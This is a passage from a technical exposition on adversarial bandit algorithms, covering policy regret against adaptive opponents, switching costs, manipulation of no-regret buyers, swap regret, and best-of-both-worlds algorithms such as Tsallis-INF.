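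Exp3.S is the natural choice when the best arm changes at unpredictable times, and S should count only the switches worth following. Going from five segments to six raises the bound by about 2,000, so an extra switch is worth counting if, for example, it leads to an arm that is better by 0.3 for 10,000 rounds, but not if the advantage lasts only 1,000 rounds. S needn't be exact, since an error by a factor of four raises the bound by about a quarter, as the table's row for 20 segments shows.

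Restarting suits a player who already has a working Exp3 program or who knows when changes happen, such as at a nightly software update. For gradual drift, the player can guess V and use the Rexp3 formula to calculate the restart period. For example, if the means of the arms typically move by 0.1 per 10,000 rounds, V is about 1 and the period is about 6,100 rounds.

A few records help to show whether the player forgets too slowly or too fast:

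- The leading arm's average reward over the last thousand rounds drops far below its earlier average, but its probability hardly moves. The player is forgetting too slowly, unless all the arms got worse together.
- The same arm wins in nearly every block between restarts. The player keeps paying to relearn the same thing, and longer blocks would do better.
- In Exp4, the leading strategy's estimated reward is no better than that of the uniform strategy. No strategy in the pool fits the rewards, and tuning γ will not help.

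Comparing the leading arm with neglected ones is harder because the player has little recent data on them. With γ = 0.0646, the player draws each neglected arm about once in 155 rounds. Estimating such an arm's average reward to within about 0.1 can take 15,000 rounds, so the player may not notice for much of the game that it has become slightly better.

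## When rewards react to earlier choices

Regret bounds still hold when an opponent in a game, or a seller who sets prices, responds to what the player has done. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, low regret also means the player does nearly as well as any strategy could guarantee. But in other games, a player can have no regret and still do badly.

### Unknown zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the row player's gain is the column player's loss. Here is a small one, with the row player's payoffs:

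| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 |

A row player who chooses Top with probability 1/3 earns an average of 1/3 whichever column the opponent picks, and no other mixture guarantees more. This average is the value of the game, v. A player normally needs to know the payoffs to find the right mixture. Auer and colleagues showed that a player who knows only the number of their own moves and the range of the payoffs can earn almost v by treating each move as an arm.

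The proof takes a few lines. Let xᵢ(t) be the payoff of move i against the column that the opponent plays in round t. The opponent may choose that column after studying all earlier draws, so this is an adaptive adversary, and the loss version of Exp3 keeps pseudo-regret below √(2KT ln K). Let p₁, …, p_K be the mixture that guarantees v. The largest of K numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, so

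maxᵢ E[Σₜ xᵢ(t)] ≥ E[Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ(t)] ≥ vT.

The second step holds because the inner sum is what the mixture earns on average against that round's column, which is never less than v. Subtracting the pseudo-regret and dividing by T gives

expected payoff per round ≥ v − √(2K ln K / T).

Over 100,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.005 in the game above and 0.021 in a game with ten moves. These limits do not depend on how many moves the opponent has, and they are multiplied by b − a if payoffs run from a to b. Auer and colleagues state the result for Exp3.1, which does not need to know T, and their proof gives a limit of 0.161 for ten moves.

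The learner can also earn more than v. Against an opponent who always plays Left, the fixed mixture earns only 1/3, while the learner learns to play Top and averages at least 0.994. If both sides learn this way, their average play approaches optimal play. With ten moves each, the row player's expected frequencies form a mixture that guarantees at least v − 0.043, because each side's regret adds at most 0.021 to the error.

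Hannan consistency extends the idea to games with any number of players and any payoffs. It means that regret per round vanishes with probability one. Regret here is how much more the player would have earned by always making the best single move, with everyone else's moves unchanged. The restarted version of Exp3.P is Hannan-consistent even for players who see only their own payoffs and do not know how many others are playing. But holding the others' moves fixed is a strange assumption when they react to the player's earlier choices.

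### No regret against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round 1 and then copying the player's previous move. A player who always defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on. A player who always cooperates gets 3 every time. Over 100,000 rounds:

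| Player | Total | Best fixed move against the opponent's actual moves | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 100,004 | Defect: 100,004 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 300,000 | Defect: 500,000 | 200,000 |

Ordinary regret ranks the two players in the wrong order. No player could have collected the 500,000 in the last row, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

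A low-regret algorithm cannot avoid this trap. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting pays at least 1 more than cooperating, so each time the player cooperates, the regret against constant defection grows by at least 1. For two arms and payoffs up to 5, Exp3's regret bound is about 2,630, so the player cooperates in at most about 2,630 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat cooperates at most one more time than the player does, which limits the player's expected total to about 110,500, or 1.1 per round.

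*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about two learners. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each.

Policy regret repairs the comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the outcome of round t as a function fₜ of all the player's choices so far. In terms of rewards, and with X₁, X₂, … for the player's actual choices, their definition is

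policy regret = max over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y) − E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)].

Ordinary regret uses fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) in the first sum, as if the opponent would still have reacted to the player's real moves had the player made different ones. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection has a policy regret of 199,996, and constant cooperation has none. The two measures agree when the adversary is oblivious, but otherwise they can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. Constant cooperation against tit-for-tat is a simple counterexample, since it has no policy regret but high ordinary regret.

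### Opponents with long memories

No algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the first choice. It picks an arm that the player has probability p of drawing in round 1. If the player draws that arm, every arm has a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise every arm has a loss of 0. The policy regret is then about pT, while the ordinary regret is zero because all arms are equal in every round. With ten arms and 100,000 rounds, some arm has p of at least 0.1, so the adversary can force a policy regret of about 10,000. It can force about 90,000 if it triggers the losses after any first choice except the one the player is least likely to make.

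The prisoner's dilemma is a less contrived example. One opponent always cooperates, so constant defection is the best policy. Another cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever, so constant cooperation is best. The player can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the second opponent's cooperation. Let q be the probability that the player defects at least once in the first half of the game if the opponent keeps cooperating until then. Policy regret is at least about (1 − q)T against the first opponent and qT against the second, so one of them is at least 50,000. Randomising changes q but cannot make both regrets small.

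An adversary can also exploit Exp3's own calculations. Arora and colleagues describe one that computes the probabilities Exp3 would use after the choices made so far, and sets each arm's loss equal to its probability. The loss version of Exp3 divides the drawn arm's loss by that same probability, so its estimate is always exactly 1. Each arm's estimated total is then the number of times it has been drawn, so Exp3 favours the arms it has drawn least and stays close to uniform. Its expected loss is at least 1/10 per round, or 10,000 in the running example. If a player always chooses the same arm, the adversary's calculation drives that arm's probability, and therefore its loss, towards zero, and the total loss is only about 49.

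Learning becomes possible again if each round's reward depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. In Arora and colleagues' solution, the player draws an arm, keeps it for a block of τ rounds, and gives the learning algorithm the block's average reward as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the last m choices were all the current arm, so the rewards are the same as if the player had used that arm from the start.

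Using the loss version of Exp3, this gives

policy regret ≤ √(2KTτ ln K) + mT/τ,

plus at most τ if the last block is incomplete. The first term is Exp3's regret over T/τ blocks, each worth up to τ. The second allows an error of 1 in each of the first m rounds of every block. Longer blocks make the first term larger and the second smaller, and the best length is of order T^(1/3), which makes the bound of order T^(2/3). In the running case with m = 1, blocks of 20 rounds give about 14,600.

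Blocks of 50 rounds work well against tit-for-tat. A block of defection earns an average of slightly more than 1 per round and a block of cooperation earns almost 3, so the algorithm now learns to cooperate. The bound guarantees an expected total of at least 271,000, compared with at most 110,500 without blocks. The player does not need to know m, as long as the blocks are longer than m.

Limited memory is a stronger assumption than it may appear because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an early move can change what the opponents do next, and those changes can influence later moves long after everyone has forgotten the first one. They propose an alternative measure, Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the player with strategies that may respond to history, such as tit-for-tat. This regret still grows in proportion to T in the worst case unless the strategies depend only weakly on the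 distant past. It is also harder to minimise because the problem is no longer convex.

Two 2026 papers apply policy regret to more complex settings. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* considers opponents who respond to the player's last m policies, in games whose state the player only partly sees. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, study language-model agents that store lessons from earlier tasks. They compare an agent with complete alternative procedures, each evaluated with the consequences of its own past actions, and give conditions under which the average excess loss approaches zero. Their result does not improve the rate for the bandit problem.

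### What it costs to switch

The simplest kind of memory is a cost for switching arms. A factory may have to reconfigure its production line, or an investor may have to end one adviser's contract and negotiate another. If each switch costs 1, the total cost in a round depends only on the current and previous choices, so m is 1 and playing in blocks gives regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors.

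*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) constructs an adversary that prevents the player from learning with few switches. If rewards were independent coin tosses, a player could try one arm for 5,000 rounds, then another for 5,000, and compare them after a single switch. The adversary instead makes the losses follow a random walk. The losses of two arms rise and fall together, with one always lower by a small gap ε. A player who stays on one arm sees only the steps of the walk, which look the same on either arm. Only a switch provides evidence about which arm is better, because the observed loss then changes by ε in addition to the random step.

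With steps of ordinary size, the player needs about 1/ε² switches to detect a gap of ε between the arms. A player who never finds the better arm loses about εT over T rounds. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) makes both quantities T^(2/3), which is about 2,150 for 100,000 rounds.

After many rounds, this simple walk drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with a multi-scale random walk, in which each round's loss is the loss from some earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is the current round's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0. Round 12 (1100) therefore builds on round 8 (1000), which builds on the starting value. Each loss in the first 100,000 rounds adds up at most 17 noise terms, so the walk stays within range if the noise is small enough. A switch can reveal the gap only through later rounds that build directly on rounds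 before the switch, and there are at most 17 of those. The player therefore still has to switch often to learn much.

The theorem's explicit lower bound, K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T), is only 2.8 in the running case, so the theorem matters for its growth rate. A player who sees every arm's loss can keep regret at order √(T ln K) even with switching costs. Dekel and colleagues knew of no earlier problem in which bandit feedback changed the exponent of T. The result also shows that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for policy regret against opponents with limited memory.

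An adversary can force Exp3 to switch in a constant fraction of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so its usual √T bound does not limit regret once large switching costs are counted. In the running case, blocks of 20 rounds limit the player to 5,000 switches, but their bound improves on the one for plain Exp3 only if each switch costs more than about 0.08. For blocks of two rounds, the threshold is about 0.018.

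### Selling to an Exp3 buyer

An opponent can profit from a learner without reacting to anything during play. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose bidding program runs Exp3. They cite a study of Bing advertising auctions in which most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning.

In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, at random. The buyer runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each of these values. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 25,000 over 100,000 rounds. (Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all do equally well.)

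The seller instead accepts bids of 0 or 1 only. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item, which is free for the first 50,000 rounds and costs 1 after that. If each copy simply plays the bid with the higher total so far, the following happens:

- The copy for value 1 always buys, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- The copy for value 1/2 gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second. Its total reaches zero only at the end, so it also buys throughout.
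- The copy for value 1/4 gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so its total reaches zero after about 66,667 rounds and it stops buying.

The seller collects 1 in every round from 50,001 to 66,667, and in half of the rounds after that. Total revenue is about 33,300. By offering more bids and carefully timing when each is free or expensive, a seller can collect almost the item's entire average value, 50,000, and leave the buyer with almost nothing. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended this to auctions with several such buyers.

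The seller here is an oblivious adversary because it fixes all the prices before play. Policy regret equals ordinary regret, and both are close to zero. The buyer does as well as the best fixed bid, but the seller has arranged the prices so that no fixed bid is worth much.

The scheme works against any *mean-based* algorithm, one that almost never chooses an arm whose total reward so far is well below another's. Common versions of Exp3 and Hedge have this property. Refusing to bid more than the item is worth helps, but the seller can still earn about 29,200 in a similar example by lowering prices over time.

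To prevent this, Braverman and colleagues have each copy also compare itself with the copies for lower values. The copy for value 1/2 ends with nothing, but would have kept about 4,170 if it had stopped when the copy for value 1/4 did. If the buyer's algorithm has low regret for these comparisons too, the seller can earn at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus a term that grows more slowly than T.

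### Swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask the same question about games in general in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent can earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. Under mild conditions, the opponent can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner. The opponent can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner with three or more moves.

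The table adapts their example. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the opponent announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner prefers Middle.

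Suppose the opponent plays Top for 50,000 rounds and then Bottom for 50,000, and the learner always plays the move with the highest total so far. In the first half the learner plays Left and earns 5,000. After the switch to Bottom, the learner keeps playing Left and loses that 5,000 over the next 5,000 rounds. Right then leads with a total of 0, because Middle is still recovering from its losses in the first half and only catches up at the end. The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 45,000 rounds, or 90,000 in total. The learner earns 0 overall. Playing Middle or Right in every round would also have earned 0, so the learner's regret is 0.

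Swap regret detects the mistake by measuring how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one arm with another, choosing a separate replacement for each arm. Here the learner played Right in 45,000 rounds in which Middle would have given a reward of 1, so the swap regret is 45,000.

Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by at most a vanishing amount per round. Low swap regret means that, in the rounds where the learner plays a particular move, that move is nearly the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's moves in those rounds. The opponent could have announced those frequencies as a mixed strategy, so its average payoff in those rounds is at most about the Stackelberg value. Ordinary low regret is enough in constant-sum games, and also when the learner has only two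 moves, because it then implies low swap regret.

Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which some opponent gains an amount of order T above the Stackelberg value. Blum and Mansour's conversion turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so a player with a modest number of arms can get this protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes, however, that the opponent's advantage can shrink very slowly, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. For such games, *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) reports that efficient algorithms can keep a variant called profile swap regret low, which is enough to prevent manipulation.

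Several learners facing one opponent are harder to protect than a single learner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every program has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. The researchers constructed programs that prevent this without sharing random numbers, but these programs must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no set of efficient programs can prevent it in all games, under a standard assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute.

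A player with no swap regret can still do badly against tit-for-tat. Defecting is the better reply to either of the opponent's moves, so constant defection has no swap regret, yet it earns 1 per round instead of 3. A player who expects both problems needs to consider how the opponent will react as well as the replacements for each arm.

### What the random draw protects

The proof for zero-sum games does not use the opponent's payoffs, so it applies to any repeated game. On average, a player running Exp3 earns at least close to their *security level*, the most that a player who knew the payoffs could guarantee against any opponent. This holds even if the opponent studies the algorithm and every past draw. The security level is the value v in a zero-sum game, 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and 0 for the buyer, who can always decline to bid.

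If the player doesn't choose at random, an opponent who knows the player's rule can predict each choice and do more damage. In the game with Top and Bottom, the opponent can play Right when it predicts Top and Left when it predicts Bottom, which leaves the player with 0 instead of about 1/3. A random draw prevents this, as in matching pennies, because it hides the current choice from the opponent.

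Choosing at random does not protect the player against a plan that works without predicting the choice. Tit-for-tat responds to the player's previous move, so it has no need to predict the next one. The seller sets prices based on how the buyer's totals will grow, and would gain nothing from knowing each bid in advance. More randomness would not help in either case, because the loss comes from what the player is trying to maximise.

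A player who suspects that rewards depend on past choices can test this by playing one arm for a few hundred rounds in a row, starting at several randomly chosen times. If the arm's average reward regularly rises or falls after the first few rounds of each trial, the opponent is probably reacting, and the player can estimate how long the blocks should be from the number of rounds the average takes to settle. The test can miss an opponent who punishes a choice permanently, and running it may trigger that punishment.

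## What the protection costs when rewards are well behaved

Exp3 protects a player against rewards chosen by an adversary, but there may be no adversary. Clicks on advertisements, for example, may be independent draws from fixed distributions, in which case a rule designed for the stochastic bandit collects more reward than Exp3.

Of the ten coins in the first section, nine are fair and one lands heads 60% of the time, so every bad arm has a gap of 0.1. The table gives rough calculations of pseudo-regret on these coins for UCB with α = 3 and for the original Exp3 with γ tuned to each horizon. The first row uses the Lai and Robbins formula for the best possible long-run rate.

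| | T = 100,000 | T = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Robbins formula | 510 | 710 |
| UCB | about 1,200 | about 2,100 |
| Exp3 | about 2,200 | about 21,000 |

UCB mostly stops playing a fair coin once the coin's bonus is too small to make up for the gap between its average reward and the best arm's, which takes about 1,300 plays in the shorter game. The number of plays this takes grows like ln T, while Exp3's regret grows like √T, so Exp3's regret is ten times UCB's in the longer game.

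Uniform draws account for only about 100 of Exp3's regret of 2,200. Nearly all the rest, about 1,990, comes from learning slowly. A gap of Δ takes time proportional to 1/Δ to show up in the weights and adds Δ to the regret each round until then, so the gap cancels and leaves (K ln K)/γ. Exp3 therefore doesn't benefit from an easier problem. If the good coin had an edge of 0.3, UCB's regret would fall to about 480, while Exp3's would be about 2,300. Dropping the uniform draws doesn't fix this either, because the loss version, with its fixed rate of 0.00215, still incurs regret of about (ln K)/η = 1,070 while learning.

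### Testing for an adversary

One remedy is to start with a stochastic rule and abandon it if the rewards stop looking stochastic. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, made this work with an algorithm called SAO. With two arms it has three phases:

1. The player draws both arms with equal probability until their estimated average rewards differ by at least 24C/√t, where C is of order ln T.
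2. If this happens after τ rounds, the player concentrates on the leading arm and draws the other with probability τ/(2t) in round t. After every round the player checks that the estimated gap is still about the same size, and that each arm's importance-weighted average agrees with the plain average of its observed rewards.
3. If a check fails, the player switches to Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

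The second check works because the two averages weight the rounds differently. The importance-weighted average estimates an arm's average reward over all rounds, whereas the plain average gives more weight to periods when the player drew the arm most often. On stochastic rewards both estimate the same mean, so a clear disagreement means the rewards have changed.

For K arms, SAO's regret is of order (K/Δ)(ln T)² ln K on stochastic rewards, where Δ is the smallest gap, and √(KT)(ln T)^(3/2) ln K on any other rewards. The constants are far too large for practical use. With C = ln T and T = 100,000, a gap of 0.1 would pass the test in step 1 only after about 7.6 million rounds, and even a gap of 1 would need 76,000 rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

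### What no player can have at once

SAO's stochastic regret has a factor of (ln T)², while UCB's has a factor of ln T. Auer and Chiang (2016) showed in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that whether the extra factor of ln T is necessary depends on which kind of regret the player wants to limit against an adversary.

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Split the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before, which gives about ln T phases. A player whose pseudo-regret is of order ln T can play arm 2 only about ln T times in total, so in some phase the expected number of plays of arm 2 is at most a constant that does not grow with T.

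The adversary raises arm 2's probability to 5/8 from the start of that phase. With only a handful of plays of arm 2, the player can easily miss the change and lose 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The phase is more than twice as long as all the earlier ones together, so arm 1's earlier advantage cannot make up for this loss. Auer and Chiang proved that if a player's stochastic pseudo-regret grows more slowly than (ln T)², an oblivious adversary can force a regret close to order T with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/T. This rules out a high-probability guarantee of order √T, up to logarithms, for such a player.

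The argument does not apply to pseudo-regret because a player who notices the change earns 1/2 from arm 1 early on and 5/8 from arm 2 later, which beats both fixed arms. The resulting negative regret can offset the bad runs in the average. An adaptive adversary can prevent this by returning arm 2 to 3/8 as soon as the player has tried it more than a few times, so logarithmic stochastic regret also rules out √T *expected* regret against an adaptive adversary.

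Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO, achieves pseudo-regret of order ln T on stochastic rewards and K√(T ln T) otherwise. To keep regret that low on stochastic rewards, SAPO must play bad arms rarely, which makes each test of an arm unreliable. It therefore switches to Exp3.P only after about ln T tests have flagged the same arm.

### Regret that limits itself

Zimmert and Seldin found that the player does not need to test which kind of rewards it faces. Tsallis-INF, the algorithm that removed the logarithm from the worst-case bound, also has pseudo-regret of order ln T on stochastic rewards if its learning rate falls like 1/√t.

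Lee and Orabona's note of November 2025 gives the shortest proof. It uses the learning rate 1/√t. For any arm j, the usual split into penalty and stability leads to

pseudo-regret ≤ 16 Σₜ (1/√t) Σ_{i≠j} E[√pᵢ(t)].

Importantly, the inner sum omits arm j. Subtracting the same number from every arm's estimated loss leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the proof can subtract arm j's loss from all the estimates whenever the player draws arm j. If arm j has nearly all the probability, its estimate is close to its actual loss, and almost nothing remains after the subtraction.

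For arbitrary rewards, the inner sum is at most √(K − 1), and the total is at most 32√((K − 1)T). For stochastic rewards with a single best arm, let j be that arm. The pseudo-regret is then also exactly

Σₜ Σ_{i≠j} Δᵢ E[pᵢ(t)],

since each play of arm i costs Δᵢ on average. Now write the regret as twice itself minus itself, using the upper bound for the first part and this identity for the second:

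pseudo-regret ≤ Σₜ Σ_{i≠j} E[32√pᵢ/√t − Δᵢpᵢ].

An expression of the form a√p − bp is never larger than a²/(4b), so each term is at most 256/(Δᵢt). The sum of 1/t over the game is at most 1 + ln T, and therefore

pseudo-regret ≤ 256 Σ_{i≠j} (1 + ln T)/Δᵢ.

The regret grows in proportion to a bad arm's probability, while its upper bound grows only with the square root of that probability, so the regret would exceed the bound if bad arms kept a large probability for long. A bad arm's probability in round t must therefore be, on average, at most of order 1/(Δᵢ²t), which adds up to about (ln T)/Δᵢ² plays over T rounds.

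This also explains the choice of the square root among the Tsallis regularisers. The square root produces probabilities of order 1/(Δᵢ²t) with a scale that does not depend on the unknown gaps, whereas another power would need a different scale for each arm, set by those gaps.

Zimmert and Seldin's longer proof gives much smaller constants. With ordinary estimates, their bound is

Σ_{i≠j} (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8,

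where Δ_min is the smallest gap. For ten arms with gaps of 0.1, this is about 5,290 at 100,000 rounds, which is worse than the 4,001 that the algorithm guarantees on every table. The logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 190,000 rounds. At ten million rounds it is about 7,000, compared with 40,000. With gaps of 0.3, it is already useful in the running case, at about 1,800.

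The less noisy estimates reduce the leading term to Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ, which is about twice the best possible when gaps are small and mean rewards are near 1/2. They also add a term of 28K ln T, which is about 3,200 in the running case.

The proof needs a single best arm, because it can leave only one arm out of the sum. Shinji Ito removed this condition in 2021. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, went further and proved that the expected probability of choosing each inferior arm in round t falls like 1/t, even if several arms tie for best.

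Such small probabilities make the estimated totals unreliable as measurements. When an arm has probability 1/t, a single loss of 1 adds t to its estimate, so the estimated totals can fluctuate by as much as the true totals differ. *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that the chance of the wrong arm having the lowest estimated loss shrinks, but no faster than about 1/t². If the rewards are stochastic, the plain average of each arm's observed rewards is usually a better way to measure how much worse an arm is.

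### When some rewards are corrupted

Real data may be mostly stochastic with occasional interference, such as bots clicking on advertisements. The total corruption C is the largest change that the interference makes to any arm's loss in each round, summed over all rounds.

A small amount of corruption is enough to make UCB fail. Suppose nine coins are fair and the tenth lands heads 80% of the time, a gap of 0.3. An adversary who knows the rule can predict when UCB will play the tenth coin and set its reward to 0 only in those rounds. After about 60 such plays, the coin's bonus no longer makes up for its average of 0, and UCB hardly ever plays it again over 100,000 rounds. The regret is about 30,000, even though C is at most 60.

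In the proof for Tsallis-INF, corruption weakens only the identity. Interference can shift the player's total loss by at most C and the best arm's by at most C, so

pseudo-regret ≥ Σₜ Σ_{i≠j} Δᵢ E[pᵢ(t)] − 2C.

Instead of subtracting this relation once, Zimmert and Seldin subtract λ times it, for some λ between 0 and 1. Apart from small terms, the bound becomes S/λ + 2λC, where S is of order Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ. When C is small, λ = 1 is best and the corruption adds 2C. When 2C exceeds S, the best λ is √(S/(2C)), and the bound is 2√(2SC). For the coins with a gap of 0.3, the full formulas give:

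| Corruption C | Bound on pseudo-regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 3,790 |
| above about 1,110 | 4,001 (the worst-case bound) |

Interference in about 1% of the rounds is therefore enough to erase the advantage of the logarithmic bound, but the guarantee for arbitrary rewards still holds.

### Means that drift together

The identity requires only that the gaps stay fixed, so the arms' means can rise and fall together by the same amount, as when every advertisement gets more clicks at the weekend or congestion slows all ten routes. The same bound for Tsallis-INF still holds.

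UCB can fail here even without a malicious opponent, because it compares averages from different periods. Suppose arm A's reward is always 0.1 higher than arm B's, and both arms have an observed average of 0.4 when conditions improve, raising the rewards to 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If the player is on B at that point, B's average rises with every play, while A's stays at 0.4 because the player isn't choosing it. If the player has already tried A 20,000 times, A's bonus is only about 0.03, so the player can stay on the worse arm until conditions change again.

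Zimmert and Seldin tested this in simulations of up to ten million rounds, each repeated 100 times, varying the number of arms and the size of the gaps. They also included Thompson sampling, a rule that keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest value.

In the first experiment, the best arm had a fixed mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the others had (1 − Δ)/2. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, closely followed by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates. Tsallis-INF with ordinary estimates was third. UCB and Exp3 did clearly worse, as did Exp3++, a version of Exp3 that explores more to measure the gaps. Broad, an earlier best-of-both-worlds algorithm, had constants too large for practical use.

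In the second experiment, the mean losses alternated between two settings. In the first, the best arm had a mean loss of 0 and the others Δ; in the second, the best arm had 1 − Δ and the others 1. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the previous one. The regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to T, while the shifts hardly affected the other algorithms.

Choosing at random was not enough to protect Thompson sampling, because it draws from beliefs that assume fixed means, and those beliefs go wrong in the same way as UCB's averages. Importance-weighted estimates avoid this problem because, on average, each arm's estimate equals its true loss in every round, even though the player draws only one arm.

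These phases were designed to expose the weakness, so the results do not show how often Thompson sampling performs poorly on real data. The first experiment, which used ordinary stochastic rewards, had a more surprising result. Tsallis-INF had lower regret than UCB, so the only disadvantage of its protection was slightly higher regret than Thompson sampling.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Another way to make follow-the-leader unpredictable is to add fresh random noise to the estimates. In each round of follow-the-perturbed-leader, the player draws a noise value Zᵢ for every arm and plays the arm with the smallest

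L̂ᵢ − Zᵢ/η.

The distribution of the noise determines the choice probabilities. Kim, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits*, note that Gumbel noise gives exactly Exp3. Pareto noise with shape a has a heavier tail, exceeding z with probability 1/(1 + z)^a. When a = 2, a trailing arm's chance of being chosen therefore falls roughly as the inverse square of its distance from the leader, much as in Tsallis-INF.

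The player can choose an arm without calculating its probability, but needs that probability to estimate the arm's loss. The standard solution is to redraw all the noise until the same arm wins again. For an arm with probability pᵢ, this takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average, so the player can use the number of attempts as an estimate of 1/pᵢ. Averaged over the arm drawn, the number of attempts is Σᵢ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = K. Each attempt uses K noise values, so ten arms require about 100 values per round. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reduced the computation per round from order K² to K log K by skipping noise that could not make the arm win, and kept a best-of-both-worlds guarantee.

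Earlier guarantees for Pareto noise covered only the shape a = 2. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) extended them to every shape above 1, using a learning rate that adapts to the probability of choosing each arm. The exact probabilities are unavailable, so the player uses a simple upper limit. An arm's probability is at most 1/(1 + η × its distance from the leader)^a. Its rank also limits its probability. The third-ranked arm, for example, cannot have a probability above 1/3, because the two arms ahead of it are at least as likely to be chosen.

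Kim and colleagues consider players who can observe one arm while collecting the reward of another, such as a radio that senses one channel while transmitting on a second. Exploring then does not directly reduce the player's reward. Their version has regret of order √(KT) against an adversary and of order K/Δ_min, independent of T, on stochastic rewards. It does not require redrawn noise or numerical optimisation.

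For an ordinary bandit with ten arms, Tsallis-INF needs only a few Newton steps per round, so using noise instead saves little computation. Noise is more attractive when the regulariser is complicated. Kim and colleagues found that general-purpose optimisation took about 130 times as long as their noise-based method, even with two arms.

### When the best arm loses little

Rewards can also be easy because one arm hardly ever fails. If the best of ten routes loses 1% of its packets, its total loss L\* over 100,000 rounds is 1,000. A *small-loss* bound replaces T with L\*, so its order is √(KL\*) = 100 instead of √(KT) = 1,000. It does not require independent draws. Exp3's bound in terms of G_max, by contrast, is small when the best arm earns little.

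For years, every explicit algorithm with such a bound had an extra logarithmic factor. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, October 2026) removed this factor. Its algorithm has pseudo-regret of order √(KL\*) + K on any rewards and Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ on stochastic rewards with one best arm. The player does not need to know L\* or T.

In the proof for plain Tsallis-INF, a small total loss doesn't guarantee a small noise term, because some arms may be very unlikely to be chosen. When an arm chosen with probability p has a loss of 1, the noise term is of order η√p, while the player's expected loss from that arm is only p. At p = one in a million, √p is a thousand times as large as p.

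Zhang therefore starts from the Tsallis-INF probabilities pᵢ and plays with slightly different ones,

qᵢ = max{0, pᵢ/Z − 4η√pᵢ},

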